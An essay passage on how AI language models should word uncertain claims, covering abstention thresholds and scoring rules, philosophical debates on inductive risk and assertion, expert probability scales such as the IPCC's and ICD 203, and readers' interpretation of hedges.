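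Exams for people have long deducted points for wrong answers, and their instructions usually say so. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong choice among five options. Answering therefore raised a student's expected score only if the chance of being right was above 20%, the success rate of blind guessing. Anthropic has used a "net score" that adds a point for a right answer and deducts a point for a wrong one, which raises that threshold to 50%. Kalai and colleagues think this is probably better than counting only right answers, but that no single threshold suits every use. For example, making up the capacity of a lift does more harm than making up the meaning of an acronym.

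They add that overstating a lift's capacity on its sign is worse than making a small mistake when helping a student. Their scoring rule applies the same penalty to every wrong answer to a question, so it can't account for how serious each one is. If one system puts the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust at seven million and another at 600,000, both lose the same number of points, although the second error is much worse.

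### Whether models follow a stated threshold

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

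Smaller models do worse. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line to the prompt that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly fewer questions at the higher threshold, when they should have declined more. Someone who measured only the abstention rate could easily have mistaken the models' response to the wording for caution.

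Part of the trouble could be that the models don't know how likely they are to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) describes its own version of the rule, in which a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one loses $t$, as an incentive that can't by itself give a model an accurate estimate of its chances. Moon therefore told the models the probability that their answer was right and asked them whether to give that answer. They averaged 0.037 on a measure where a model that follows the rule perfectly scores 1 and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The test is imperfect because some of the models seem to have also relied on their own judgment of the answer, but it suggests that they failed to apply the threshold even when they had a number to compare with it.

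Earlier tests had mixed results. As Moon summarizes them, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models abstained about equally often whatever the stated penalty, while the large models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) abstained more as the threshold rose. But those large models didn't apply the threshold literally. GPT-4o, now an old model, declined 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%.

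Training can improve how well a model follows a requested confidence threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) explains why an earlier attempt failed. The usual training method has the model make several attempts at a question, compares their rewards, and divides the differences by their spread. If the attempts produce only two outcomes, such as right and wrong, this division cancels out the size of the penalty, so losing 9 points has the same effect as losing 1. He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest rewards and penalties as training went on, so that high thresholds wouldn't dominate. As the requested threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their 4-billion-parameter model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%.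 The model clearly responded to the threshold, but 81% is still short of the 90% required at the highest setting.

A developer can also make the decision instead of the model. Moon had each model judge whether its answer was correct, corrected those judgments against a record of right and wrong answers, and released an answer only if the corrected probability was above a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 released 46% of the answers, 0.75 released 17% and 0.9 released 4%. But when Moon made the correction using one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the results at 0.75 were worse than never answering.

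A threshold doesn't replace calibration, because a system needs a good estimate of $p$ to compare with it. *Answer or Abstain* (2026), a mathematical study that uses the same scoring rule, examines how many more examples a learner needs as the threshold approaches 1. But open historical questions lack examples with known answers.

### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a hypothesis

Philosophers of science debated a similar question in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. No hypothesis is ever completely verified, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical judgment. In Rudner's example, people should demand much more certainty before accepting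 that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted that the conclusion follows from the premise but rejected the premise. He thought scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and the people who have to act can then weigh the costs. One of his reasons is that a hypothesis doesn't have a single cost of error. A batch of polio vaccine might be meant for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis that it is free from active polio virus is the same whichever use is intended. Yet the same probability could be high enough for the monkeys but too low for the children. People use a general scientific law in countless different decisions,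 so Jeffrey thought it meaningless to speak of the cost of wrongly accepting one.

Jeffrey's main example uses the same odds as the table above. A skater thinks the ice on Lake Carnegie is four times as likely to hold as to break, which gives it an 80% chance of holding. The skater should go if a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, but should stay on the bank if falling in is nine times as bad. Jeffrey observes that the skater can't arrange to fall in only part of the way. A speaker, however, can commit to less by saying "probably" instead of making a flat assertion. This makes Jeffrey's advice easier to follow when speaking than when skating, and easier still for a language model, which can attach a percentage to every sentence if its developer wants it to.

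Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 80%. This isn't convincing as a point of logic, because a person can be more confident of rain than of snow without having accepted any statement about probabilities. His argument is stronger in practice, because a report has to contain a particular number. Kim and Kang, for example, got very different probabilities for the same answers by changing the prompt. A developer who wants to display a percentage has to choose a method for producing it, and can reasonably ask what happens if the method is wrong.

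Later philosophers looked for value judgments elsewhere in the process. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas argues that earlier philosophers' attempts to keep values out of the justification of scientific claims could not completely succeed. Her article *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) examines studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who read the same slides of liver tissue disagreed about which showed tumours. Somebody had to decide how to classify the borderline slides before anyone could calculate a probability, and that decision made either false alarms or missed cancers more likely.

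Katie Steele, in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), examined how scientists report their beliefs to other people. Advisers often have to use a fixed scale with a few categories, such as "likely" and "very likely". If a scientist's view doesn't fit any category exactly, they have to decide whether to round it up or down, and the two choices carry different risks.

Rudner's argument assumes that a speaker has to accept some claim, but a speaker who can give a probability seems to avoid this. Jeffrey's assumes that the speaker can reach and report that probability without considering how bad an error would be. Douglas denies that scientists can always reach a probability this way, and Steele denies that they can always report one this way.

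Both of their objections apply to language models. Developers decide how to grade ambiguous answers, which affects the measured accuracy, and the models that Dai and Wang tested used only a handful of round numbers. But these choices usually make a modest difference. Rounding might turn 82% into 80%, which is a much smaller change than replacing "Richard III had them killed" with "I don't know". The cost-of-error view is therefore strongest where a system has to choose between a few phrasings, and much weaker where it can state a number that the reader can use.

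### What a flat assertion requires

The scoring rule treats a flat answer as a bet worth making if the odds are good enough. Timothy Williamson, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), defends a stricter standard, that people should assert only what they know. He supports it with a lottery example. Suppose someone has one of a million tickets, and the draw has happened but the result hasn't been announced. The chance that the ticket lost is 99.9999%, yet it seems wrong to tell the owner flatly "your ticket didn't win", because the speaker doesn't know that. The speaker should say that it almost certainly didn't. If Williamson is right, no threshold short of certainty is enough for a flat assertion, since the lottery claim would pass a threshold of 99.99% and still be wrong to assert.

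In *Norms of Assertion* (2007), Jennifer Lackey argues that a speaker can properly assert a claim without knowing it, as long as she has reasonable grounds for believing it and asserts it partly because of those grounds. In one of her examples, a creationist schoolteacher called Stella teaches her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, because she recognizes that the evidence supports it. Stella doesn't believe the claim, so on most accounts she doesn't know it, yet she seems to be doing her job properly. Lackey's standard is convenient to apply to language models because it focuses on the quality of the grounds and doesn't require anyone to settle whether a model believes what it outputs.

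Neither standard directly requires a speaker to be surer when more is at stake. Lackey's can easily allow for it, because grounds that are reasonable for one purpose may not be for another. Williamson's allows for it only if knowledge itself depends on the stakes. Jason Stanley argues that it does in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), using the example of a couple who remember that their bank was open on a recent Saturday. On his view, they know it will be open this Saturday if little depends on it, but the same memory isn't enough if missing a deposit would be disastrous. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019), Rose, Machery and colleagues gave people in many countries a similar story and found that raising the stakes had little or no effect on whether they thought the character knew. This doesn't settle how careful speakers ought to be, but it weakens the claim that people's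 everyday use of "know" already takes the consequences of a mistake into account.

The disagreement with the scoring rule is smaller than it looks, because an answer isn't always an assertion. If a test tells a model to make its best guess, "Richard III" means "my best guess is Richard III", and neither Williamson nor Lackey has any reason to object. A stated threshold acts as a hedge, since readers know how sure the model had to be. But users rarely specify a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and a hidden one can mislead readers. If a company privately sets its product to answer at 60% confidence, and the product gives unhedged answers, readers will take them as nearly certain.

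### One sentence in a quiz, on a label and in a court filing

The sentence "Richard III had the Princes in the Tower killed" could appear in a school quiz, on a museum label or in a court filing. If it has an 80% chance of being right, it is worth stating without a hedge only if being wrong would be less than four times as bad as being right would be good.

When a pupil plays the quiz against a chatbot, a mistake does little harm. If the chatbot names the wrong murderer, it loses a point, so it should answer. But if the chatbot writes the answer key, its error reaches every class that uses the quiz, and teachers will mark down any child who points out that nobody knows for certain. The chatbot's role in the quiz therefore matters more than the fact that it is a quiz.

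The museum label is a harder case. Thousands of people will read it, possibly for years, and they can't ask how certain the claim is, but a label that leaves out the suspects is of little use. If a mistake is three times as bad as a right answer is good, the unhedged sentence has an expected score of 0.2. If it is nine times as bad, the score is −1.0. Curators can't measure that ratio precisely enough to choose between three and nine, but they can avoid the choice by printing "probably".

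Suppose a group of researchers asks a court to allow DNA tests on the two skeletons from the Tower, and its lawyer uses a language model to draft the court filing. A flat statement that Richard III ordered the murders could mislead the judge and damage the lawyer's credibility. If such an error is 19 times as bad as a right answer is good, the threshold is 95% and the flat statement has an expected score of −3. The filing should instead describe the evidence and say that it points towards Richard. An English judge deciding the same fact in a civil case would ask only whether it was more likely than not, a threshold of about 50%. Unlike the lawyer, who can write a more careful sentence, the judge has to find for one side or the other.

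On Jeffrey's approach, the model would give the same answer, 80%, in all these cases and leave the teacher, the curator and the lawyer to decide what to do with it. This has a practical advantage, because people copy sentences from one setting to another. A pupil can paste an answer from the quiz into an essay, and a lawyer can put a question to a general chatbot that has no information about the case. The model can't tell from the question alone what the answer is for, and the word "vaccine" in Jeffrey's example poses the same problem. A business that builds a tool for drafting court filings knows how the answers will be used, and has good reason to set a higher threshold for flat statements than the maker of a trivia game. The cost-of-error view therefore suits tools with a single purpose much better than general chatbots.

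Rudner's supporters can still point out that somebody has to choose the wording of a museum label. Visitors don't want a percentage on every sentence, so a curator who is 80% sure of a claim might write "probably" or leave out the qualifier. Either choice involves a judgment about how serious a mistake would be.

Under Williamson's standard, neither the label nor the filing should state flatly that Richard was responsible, even if an error would do little harm, because nobody knows who killed the princes or even whether anyone did. The quiz answer is acceptable as a guess. Lackey's standard leaves more room for argument, because most historians think Richard was responsible but none has hard evidence. A curator could perhaps defend the flat sentence as a fair report of the balance of opinion, but the lawyer would find it harder to argue that the same grounds are good enough for a court.

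By contrast, "The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about six million Jews" meets both standards, and belongs in the quiz, on the label and in the filing without a hedge. The gravity of the subject is no reason for extra caution, because the scoring rule weights the harm of a false statement by the chance that the statement is false, which here is tiny. A hedge would also do harm by suggesting that historians have doubts. A developer who raises the threshold for whole subjects because they are sensitive can easily end up with a system that hedges on the best-documented facts about them.

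### When the costs fall on different people

All these calculations use a single value each for a right answer, a wrong answer and silence. This is reasonable for the skater, who both enjoys the skating and gets wet if the answer is wrong. With a historical claim, the people who benefit from a clear answer are often not the ones a mistake would harm.

Suppose a local museum is writing a label that says a named family betrayed its neighbours during a war, and the claim has an 80% chance of being right. For an ordinary visitor, a mistake is about as bad as a right answer is good, so the expected score is 0.6. For a member of the family, a mistake is nine times as bad, so the expected score is −1.0. If the museum gives one visitor and one relative equal weight, the average is −0.2 and it should leave the name out. If it counts four visitors for every relative, the average is 0.28 and it should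 print the name. The evidence and the harm to the family are the same in both cases, but with enough visitors, many small benefits will outweigh almost any injury to a few people.

The museum could instead protect whoever has the most to lose and use the highest threshold that anybody needs. But if the family did betray its neighbours, the neighbours' descendants may have waited decades for someone to say so, and "we don't know" would harm them too. The scoring rule doesn't count this harm, because it gives silence a score of 0 for everyone.

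Another problem is that some people lose when the truth comes out. The family might prefer silence whether or not the claim is true, and so might a government whose soldiers carried out a massacre. If their losses count in full, the threshold goes up, most of all for the claims that powerful people most want to keep quiet. A defender of the cost-of-error view can count only the harm done by false statements, and not the embarrassment of being found out. That seems right, but it depends on a judgment about which losses deserve protection, which the scoring rule can't supply. The calibration view avoids this difficulty because it doesn't take losses into account.

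A threshold can therefore turn a set of agreed costs into a consistent policy, but whoever chooses $t$ is also deciding whose costs to include and how to weigh a relative against a visitor, even if they never considered those questions.

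## The view that a system should speak with the confidence of the relevant field

Climate scientists, intelligence analysts, judges and encyclopaedia editors had to decide how to word uncertain claims long before chatbots existed. On the deference view, a language model should borrow their rules and sound about as sure of a claim as the people who study it. It should express the confidence that climate scientists have agreed on when a user asks about future heat waves, and sound about as sure as historians do when asked who killed the Princes in the Tower.

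The developer then doesn't need an answer key for questions about 1483 or a penalty for getting them wrong. Specialists have also had time to find out which wordings fail. Researchers at the National Intelligence University trace part of the American rules to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, which led Congress to require checks on how well intelligence reports express uncertainty. A published standard also helps outsiders hold a company to account. They can cite historians, for example, if its model sounds doubtful about a massacre that historians regard as proven.

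### Two meanings of "likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has two scales for expressing certainty. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains both. For the confidence scale, a team of authors grades the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. The team uses these grades to judge its confidence on five levels, from "very low" to "very high". These levels aren't probabilities. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team reports only the two grades, without a confidence level.

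The likelihood scale is for findings whose probability the team can estimate, normally with high confidence in the estimate. It pairs seven phrases with ranges. American intelligence agencies have a similar scale in a directive called ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.) The two scales use many of the same words for different probabilities:

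| Term | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Climate scientists call a claim with an 85% chance of being true "likely", while intelligence analysts call it "very likely". At 60%, climate scientists would call it "about as likely as not" and analysts would call it "likely". A general chatbot that used both scales would therefore use "likely" in two senses, and few users would notice.

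Both scales separate the probability of a claim from the quality of the evidence for it, and that distinction is more useful to a chatbot than their vocabulary. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and the evidence for that figure is excellent. Somebody who knows nothing about a question might also say 50%, which is why Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Under ICD 203, analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, in case readers confuse them. A single percentage from a language model doesn't show how good the evidence is. The model can convey both probability and evidence by writing, "Richard III was probably responsible, but the first detailed account of the killing dates from some thirty years later."

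Other rules would work well for language models too. IPCC authors may state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the team meets, because groups tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it. ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. A chatbot following that rule could not answer "nobody knows" to every hard question.

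But specialists don't always follow their own rules. National Intelligence University researchers report that agencies use confidence levels inconsistently because ICD 203 never defined them. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief, a security news site, estimates that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he wrote or edited used the ICD 203 framework. *Confident, Likely, or Both?* (Janzwood, 2020) describes similar criticism of the IPCC's authors. A model trained on experts' reports may learn these habits instead of the rules.

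### Standards of proof in court

Courts have standards for reaching a decision, which differ from standards for wording one. An English civil court asks only whether a fact is more likely than not, but a criminal jury must be sure of guilt or, in the older phrase, convinced beyond reasonable doubt. American courts also have an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for matters such as committing someone to a psychiatric hospital. Judges generally refuse to put percentages on the two higher standards.

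Each standard works as a confidence threshold, set for the same reasons as in the cost-of-error view. Criminal courts demand more confidence because convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go. But after applying the standard, a court discards the probability. In the House of Lords case *Re B* (2008), Lord Hoffmann compared the law to a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1. The court treats a fact as having happened if it meets the standard and as not having happened otherwise. A fact that a judge thinks is 55% likely can therefore look the same in the judgment as one the judge thinks is 99% likely.

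A chatbot shouldn't copy a court's all-or-nothing verdicts, because it doesn't have to choose between 0 and 1. In 1984 British television staged a trial of Richard III with barristers and a jury, and the jury acquitted him, although most historians think he was responsible. Both the acquittal and the historians' view can be reasonable, since the prosecution had to meet the criminal standard of proof. A model can safely report that "the jury found him not guilty", but it shouldn't turn that into "Richard III didn't kill his nephews".

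### What Wikipedia states in its own voice

Wikipedia's position is closer to a chatbot's, because it covers every subject for a general audience and most of its editors aren't experts on what they write about. Its neutrality policy therefore requires them to follow reliable published sources. If those sources agree on a fact, editors state it directly, "in Wikipedia's voice", rather than as somebody's opinion. If reliable sources conflict, editors attribute each view to the people who hold it.

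Under the rule of due weight, editors should give each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity among themselves or the public. They should easily be able to cite standard reference works for a majority view and name prominent supporters of a significant minority view. They should leave out a view that almost nobody holds, even if an editor can prove it, except perhaps in an article about that view.

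*Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (2025) uses this policy to define the kind of answer a model should learn to give. The people who wrote the training examples read the policy before writing them.

Due weight measures support for a view, which can differ a lot from how probable the view is. Suppose nine of ten historians think there is a 60% chance that Richard was responsible, and the tenth thinks 20%. "Most historians think Richard was responsible" is a fair summary, but the average probability they give is only 56%. A reader who is told that nine out of ten historians think so will probably be much more confident of it than any of the ten are.

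### How historians signal doubt

Historians have no numerical scale for confidence. The American Historical Association, in its *Statement on Standards of Professional Conduct* (2023), asks them not to leave out evidence that counts against their own interpretation, but it doesn't pair words with probabilities. The philosopher C. Behan McCullagh, in *Justifying Historical Descriptions* (1984), gives one of the more exact accounts of when a historian may treat a claim as true. The claim should explain the evidence better than any rival, and by enough that further research is unlikely to put a rival ahead soon. A historian applying this test has to consider what might still be found in an archive as well as what has already been found.

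Historians express doubt mainly by showing where a claim comes from. They name the witness and say how long after the events the witness wrote and whose interests the account served. They separate what a document records from what they infer from it, and they qualify single words, as Thornton does when he writes of a "probable murder".

Some historical databases make part of a field's confidence explicit. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, draw on the Seshat databank, which covers more than 600 past societies. Seshat records whether each society had, for example, writing, and marks the entry as "present", "absent", "inferred present" or "inferred absent". The inferred entries are those where direct evidence is missing or sparse.

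Applied to the three running cases, Wikipedia's rules and historians' practice would permit roughly these wordings:

| Case | Wikipedia's rules | Historians' practice |
|---|---|---|
| Holocaust | "The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about six million Jews." | The same sentence, with a source and a range for any more exact total |
| Princes in the Tower | "Most historians think Richard III was responsible. Philippa Langley argues that the boys survived." | "Richard III probably had them killed", followed by the grounds |
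| First aeroplane flight | "Historians of aviation generally credit the Wright brothers. Many Brazilians credit Santos-Dumont." | "The Wright brothers made the first controlled, powered flight." |

Historians agree that the Holocaust happened. Wikipedia's neutrality policy uses it as an example, warning editors against a sentence that presents the Nazi-hunter Simon Wiesenthal and the Holocaust denier David Irving as if each represented half of the field.

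A historian can write in her own name that Richard III "probably" had the Princes in the Tower killed and defend that to her colleagues, while a Wikipedia editor can only report that she wrote it. A chatbot could do either, and the deference view doesn't settle which, but an attributed sentence is easier to check. Neither practice allows the unqualified "Richard III had them killed". Richard may be the best suspect, but McCullagh's test requires the case against him to be so much stronger than the alternatives that the next document found wouldn't overturn it, and Thornton found a relevant will only recently.

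For the aeroplane, both practices avoid the dispute over the word "first". The historian adds adjectives until the claim is true, and the encyclopaedia lists who calls whom first. The IPCC's likelihood scale would not help here, because the dispute is mostly about a definition.

### When a field changes its mind

Experts can be wrong for a long time. Sally Hemings was enslaved at Monticello, Thomas Jefferson's Virginia plantation. A newspaper reported in 1802 that Jefferson had fathered her children, and her son Madison Hemings published his own account in 1873. According to Monticello's page for researchers, Black scholars, including W. E. B. Du Bois, were among the first to take this evidence seriously, by the 1930s. Most mainstream scholars followed later. A chatbot that deferred to mainstream historians in 1950 would have sounded doubtful about something the field now accepts.

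The wording of the eventual consensus was also disputed. After a DNA study in 1998, the Thomas Jefferson Foundation, which runs Monticello, reported a "high probability" that Jefferson was the father of one of Sally Hemings's children and said he was "most likely" the father of all six. It dropped these phrases in June 2018, and its *Monticello Affirms Thomas Jefferson Fathered Children with Sally Hemings* (2018) calls the question "a settled historical matter". The historian Frank Cogliano (2018) welcomed the change in *Sally Hemings, Thomas Jefferson, Monticello, and the Importance of Words*, because he thinks the language of probability had unintentionally suggested doubt and kept a false debate going for nearly two decades. A critic in History News Network's *The Thomas Jefferson Foundation Now Claims He Fathered Six Children with Sally Hemings* objected that the foundation had no new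 evidence.

The critic has a point if the foundation meant its wording to reflect only the evidence. But "high probability" was an awkward phrase for a claim that most specialists had come to accept, and the foundation didn't need new evidence to correct it. The episode does show that a field's wording can change while its evidence stays the same. A model that has learned from decades of books may keep repeating the older hedge.

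Supporters of deference can answer that a chatbot in 1950 would have had no better guide. If it had overruled historians about Jefferson, it would presumably have overruled them about many other things, and been wrong about most of them. This answer is good as long as the model is worse than historians at judging historical evidence. It is a weaker defence of relying only on how many experts agree. The evidence from Madison Hemings was in print, and a system that also reported the experts' reasons would have given readers a chance to notice that those reasons were poor.

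### Which experts count

The Jefferson case also shows that "the field" isn't a fixed group. In the 1930s, the field's view depended partly on whether one counted Black scholars as part of it. On who made the first aeroplane flight, it could depend on the language of the sources. A developer who weighs views by their prominence in books will find Santos-Dumont's supporters a small minority in English-language books, but probably not in books published in Brazil. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that most of Seshat's sources are in English, and that this probably makes its coverage of other parts of the world less complete.

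Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, also objects to the choice of experts. He thinks Wikipedia's present policy favors some views over others regardless of how common they are in the general population, and should no longer be called neutral. His alternative, which would take account of how common a view is, would suit questions of value better than questions of fact. The number of people who believe that the Holocaust death toll is exaggerated has no bearing on how many people died. But he is right that somebody has to decide which sources are reliable, and that this decision settles most of the dispute.

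Experts also disagree within a single field. Hauser and colleagues mention that estimates of the Roman Empire's peak population run from 50 million to over 150 million. A model can defer to that whole range, but ancient historians have no shared level of confidence in any figure within it for the model to adopt.

### Whether models know how sure the experts are

A model can speak with a field's confidence only if it can tell how confident the field is. *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected 8,094 sentences from IPCC reports, each ending in a confidence level, removed the level, and asked models to restore it on a sample of 300. With four possible levels, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Three educated people with no training in climate science were right about 36% of the time, and GPT-4 up to 47%. The models tended to overstate confidence in findings the IPCC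 had rated "low" or "medium".

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, repeated the test two years later. The best model working from memory, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still got only 48.7%, while a much smaller model they trained on the other IPCC sentences got 53.7%. Longer reasoning mostly made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse. Its accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a short reasoning allowance and fell to 35.7% with a longer one, and it became more overconfident. Overconfidence rose similarly in a second test, on 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

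With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack access to the right evidence. But the IPCC's reports are online with their labels, and the test had no safeguard against a search finding the exact sentence being tested. The high score may show only that the model could look up the experts' rating. That might be enough for the deference view, since a chatbot that finds and reports the IPCC's own label is deferring to the field. Looking up labels wouldn't help with the many questions that no panel has rated.

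The scores without search are also hard to interpret. Instead of labeling the sentences one by one, OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program that guessed the labels from words such as "suggest" and "very likely", and the program scored 40.7%. Models' scores may therefore partly reflect clues in the wording rather than knowledge of climate science. No climate scientists took the test, so nobody knows what a good score would be.

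Experts in other fields often disagree on such ratings. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), specialists rated research on microbes and cancer, and on 19 of 96 items, no two of them agreed. *AI-Assisted Hypothesis Generation for Hospital Quality Improvement* (2026) compares a model's confidence in possible causes of long hospital stays and readmissions with reviewers' ratings. The model and reviewers were within one point in 77% of cases for long stays and 71% for readmissions, but their agreement beyond chance was only moderate. It wasn't significantly different from the agreement among the reviewers, partly because the reviewers' ratings varied so much.

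History has no equivalent of the IPCC's labels, so tests of models in that field use cruder measures. In 2024 Hauser and colleagues asked seven models to choose among Seshat's four codes, and the best, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 46%. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) tested five small and medium-sized models on 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event they wrote one account that followed mainstream scholarship and one that followed a documented distortion, usually by a government or an ideological movement. The models departed from the mainstream account in 11% to 32% of replies to neutral requests, and in 81% to 97% of replies to requests for the distorted version.

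No professional historians helped to compile these accounts. The scale for grading replies that strayed also lists "mild hedging" as an imperfection, alongside soft language and minor errors. Marking down hedging is reasonable for replies about the Holocaust, but a developer who trained a model to avoid all these imperfections could teach it to sound sure about questions on which historians are uncertain.

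Even a model that meant to follow the experts would have to allow for misremembering them. Suppose it is 70% sure that specialists put a claim at 95%, and otherwise thinks they put it at 50%. The probability it should give is

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.815$$

That is "likely" on the IPCC's scale, although the model's best estimate is that the experts would say "very likely". A system that can look up the experts' view and cite it avoids most of this problem.

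### Experts' words and readers' numbers

Borrowed terms work only if readers understand them as the experts intend, and with the IPCC's terms they mostly don't. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. The IPCC defines "very likely" as above 90%, but only 3% of readers without its table of definitions gave a range entirely above 90%, as did only 6% of those who could open the table at any time.

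A later survey gathered almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that people in every sample read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC authors intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most took "very likely" to mean around 70%. A chatbot that repeated the IPCC's "very likely" would therefore leave many users much less sure than the scientists are.

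One remedy is to change the definitions. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) derived new ranges for probability words from everyday American usage. Budescu reports that British and Australian readers' estimates fell within the new ranges only about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. A model that adopted the new ranges would also no longer speak as climate scientists do.

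Printing the number beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", keeps the experts' meaning. In the international survey, it brought readers' estimates closer to the IPCC's ranges and made their interpretations of the terms more alike across languages. The second effect matters for a chatbot that answers in dozens of languages. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) argue in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* that people's understanding of hedges varies from one language to another. But this method requires a number, and historians rarely give one, so the chatbot has to supply its own.

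## The view that confidence should fit the person who asks

When climate scientists write "very likely", most readers take it to mean a much lower probability than the scientists intend. Supporters of the listener view think the wording fails even if the scientists judged the evidence well and chose the word their rules prescribe. They hold that a statement of confidence succeeds only if it leaves the listener about as sure as the evidence warrants. On this view, the right wording for a language model depends on who is reading, what they expect of a chatbot, and how people express doubt in their language.

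Good teachers already adjust how confident they sound to suit their listeners. Ten-year-olds who hear that Richard III "probably" had the Princes in the Tower killed may go home certain that he did, while the same word leaves a historian with about the right amount of doubt. A teacher who knows this tells the children that nobody is sure, and that many historians suspect Richard. People also show doubt without words. Danny Oppenheimer, a psychologist whom Bittel quotes, points out that a furrowed brow or a slow answer can reveal it, and that people have practised reading such cues since birth. A chatbot doesn't give these cues, so it has to convey doubt mostly through its wording.

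### When readers take "probably" to mean 85%

Suppose a model puts the chance that Richard III was responsible at 65%. Its developer uses "probably" for claims of about that strength, but a survey of users finds that they read the word as 85%. The figures below are invented:

| Wording | What the developer means | What readers understand |
|---|---|---|
| "possibly" | 40% | 45% |
| "more likely than not" | 55% | 66% |
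| "probably" | 65% | 85% |

On the listener view, the system should write "more likely than not" instead of "probably". A reader who believes "probably" ends up 85% sure when they should be 65% sure, which adds $(0.85-0.65)^2 = 0.04$ to their expected squared penalty. "More likely than not" adds only 0.0001.

The switch is honest as long as its purpose is to convey 65%, even though the new phrase means 55% on the developer's own scale, which readers have never seen. If the developer knows that people take "probably" to mean 85% and keeps writing it, the developer misleads them, even though the sentence isn't false by any dictionary definition. A translator makes a similar switch when the nearest foreign word has a stronger meaning than the original. The switch would be dishonest if the developer had chosen the softer phrase because Richard's admirers like it better.

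In practice, an average can hide wide disagreement among readers. Half of them might take "more likely than not" to mean 51% and the other half 81%. The average would be 66%, but every reader would be off by about 15 points. The sentence can also reach someone other than the person who asked, for example when a pupil pastes it into an essay. Writing "about 65%" seems to avoid both problems, if people agree on what the number means.

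### What "85% confident" means to users

People don't seem to agree on what a confidence label means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. Some mock-ups had a label such as "85%". Some of the eight took this as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One said high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

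Eight people are too few to show how common each reading is. But the differences matter, because someone who takes 85% to mean "already checked" has little reason to check.

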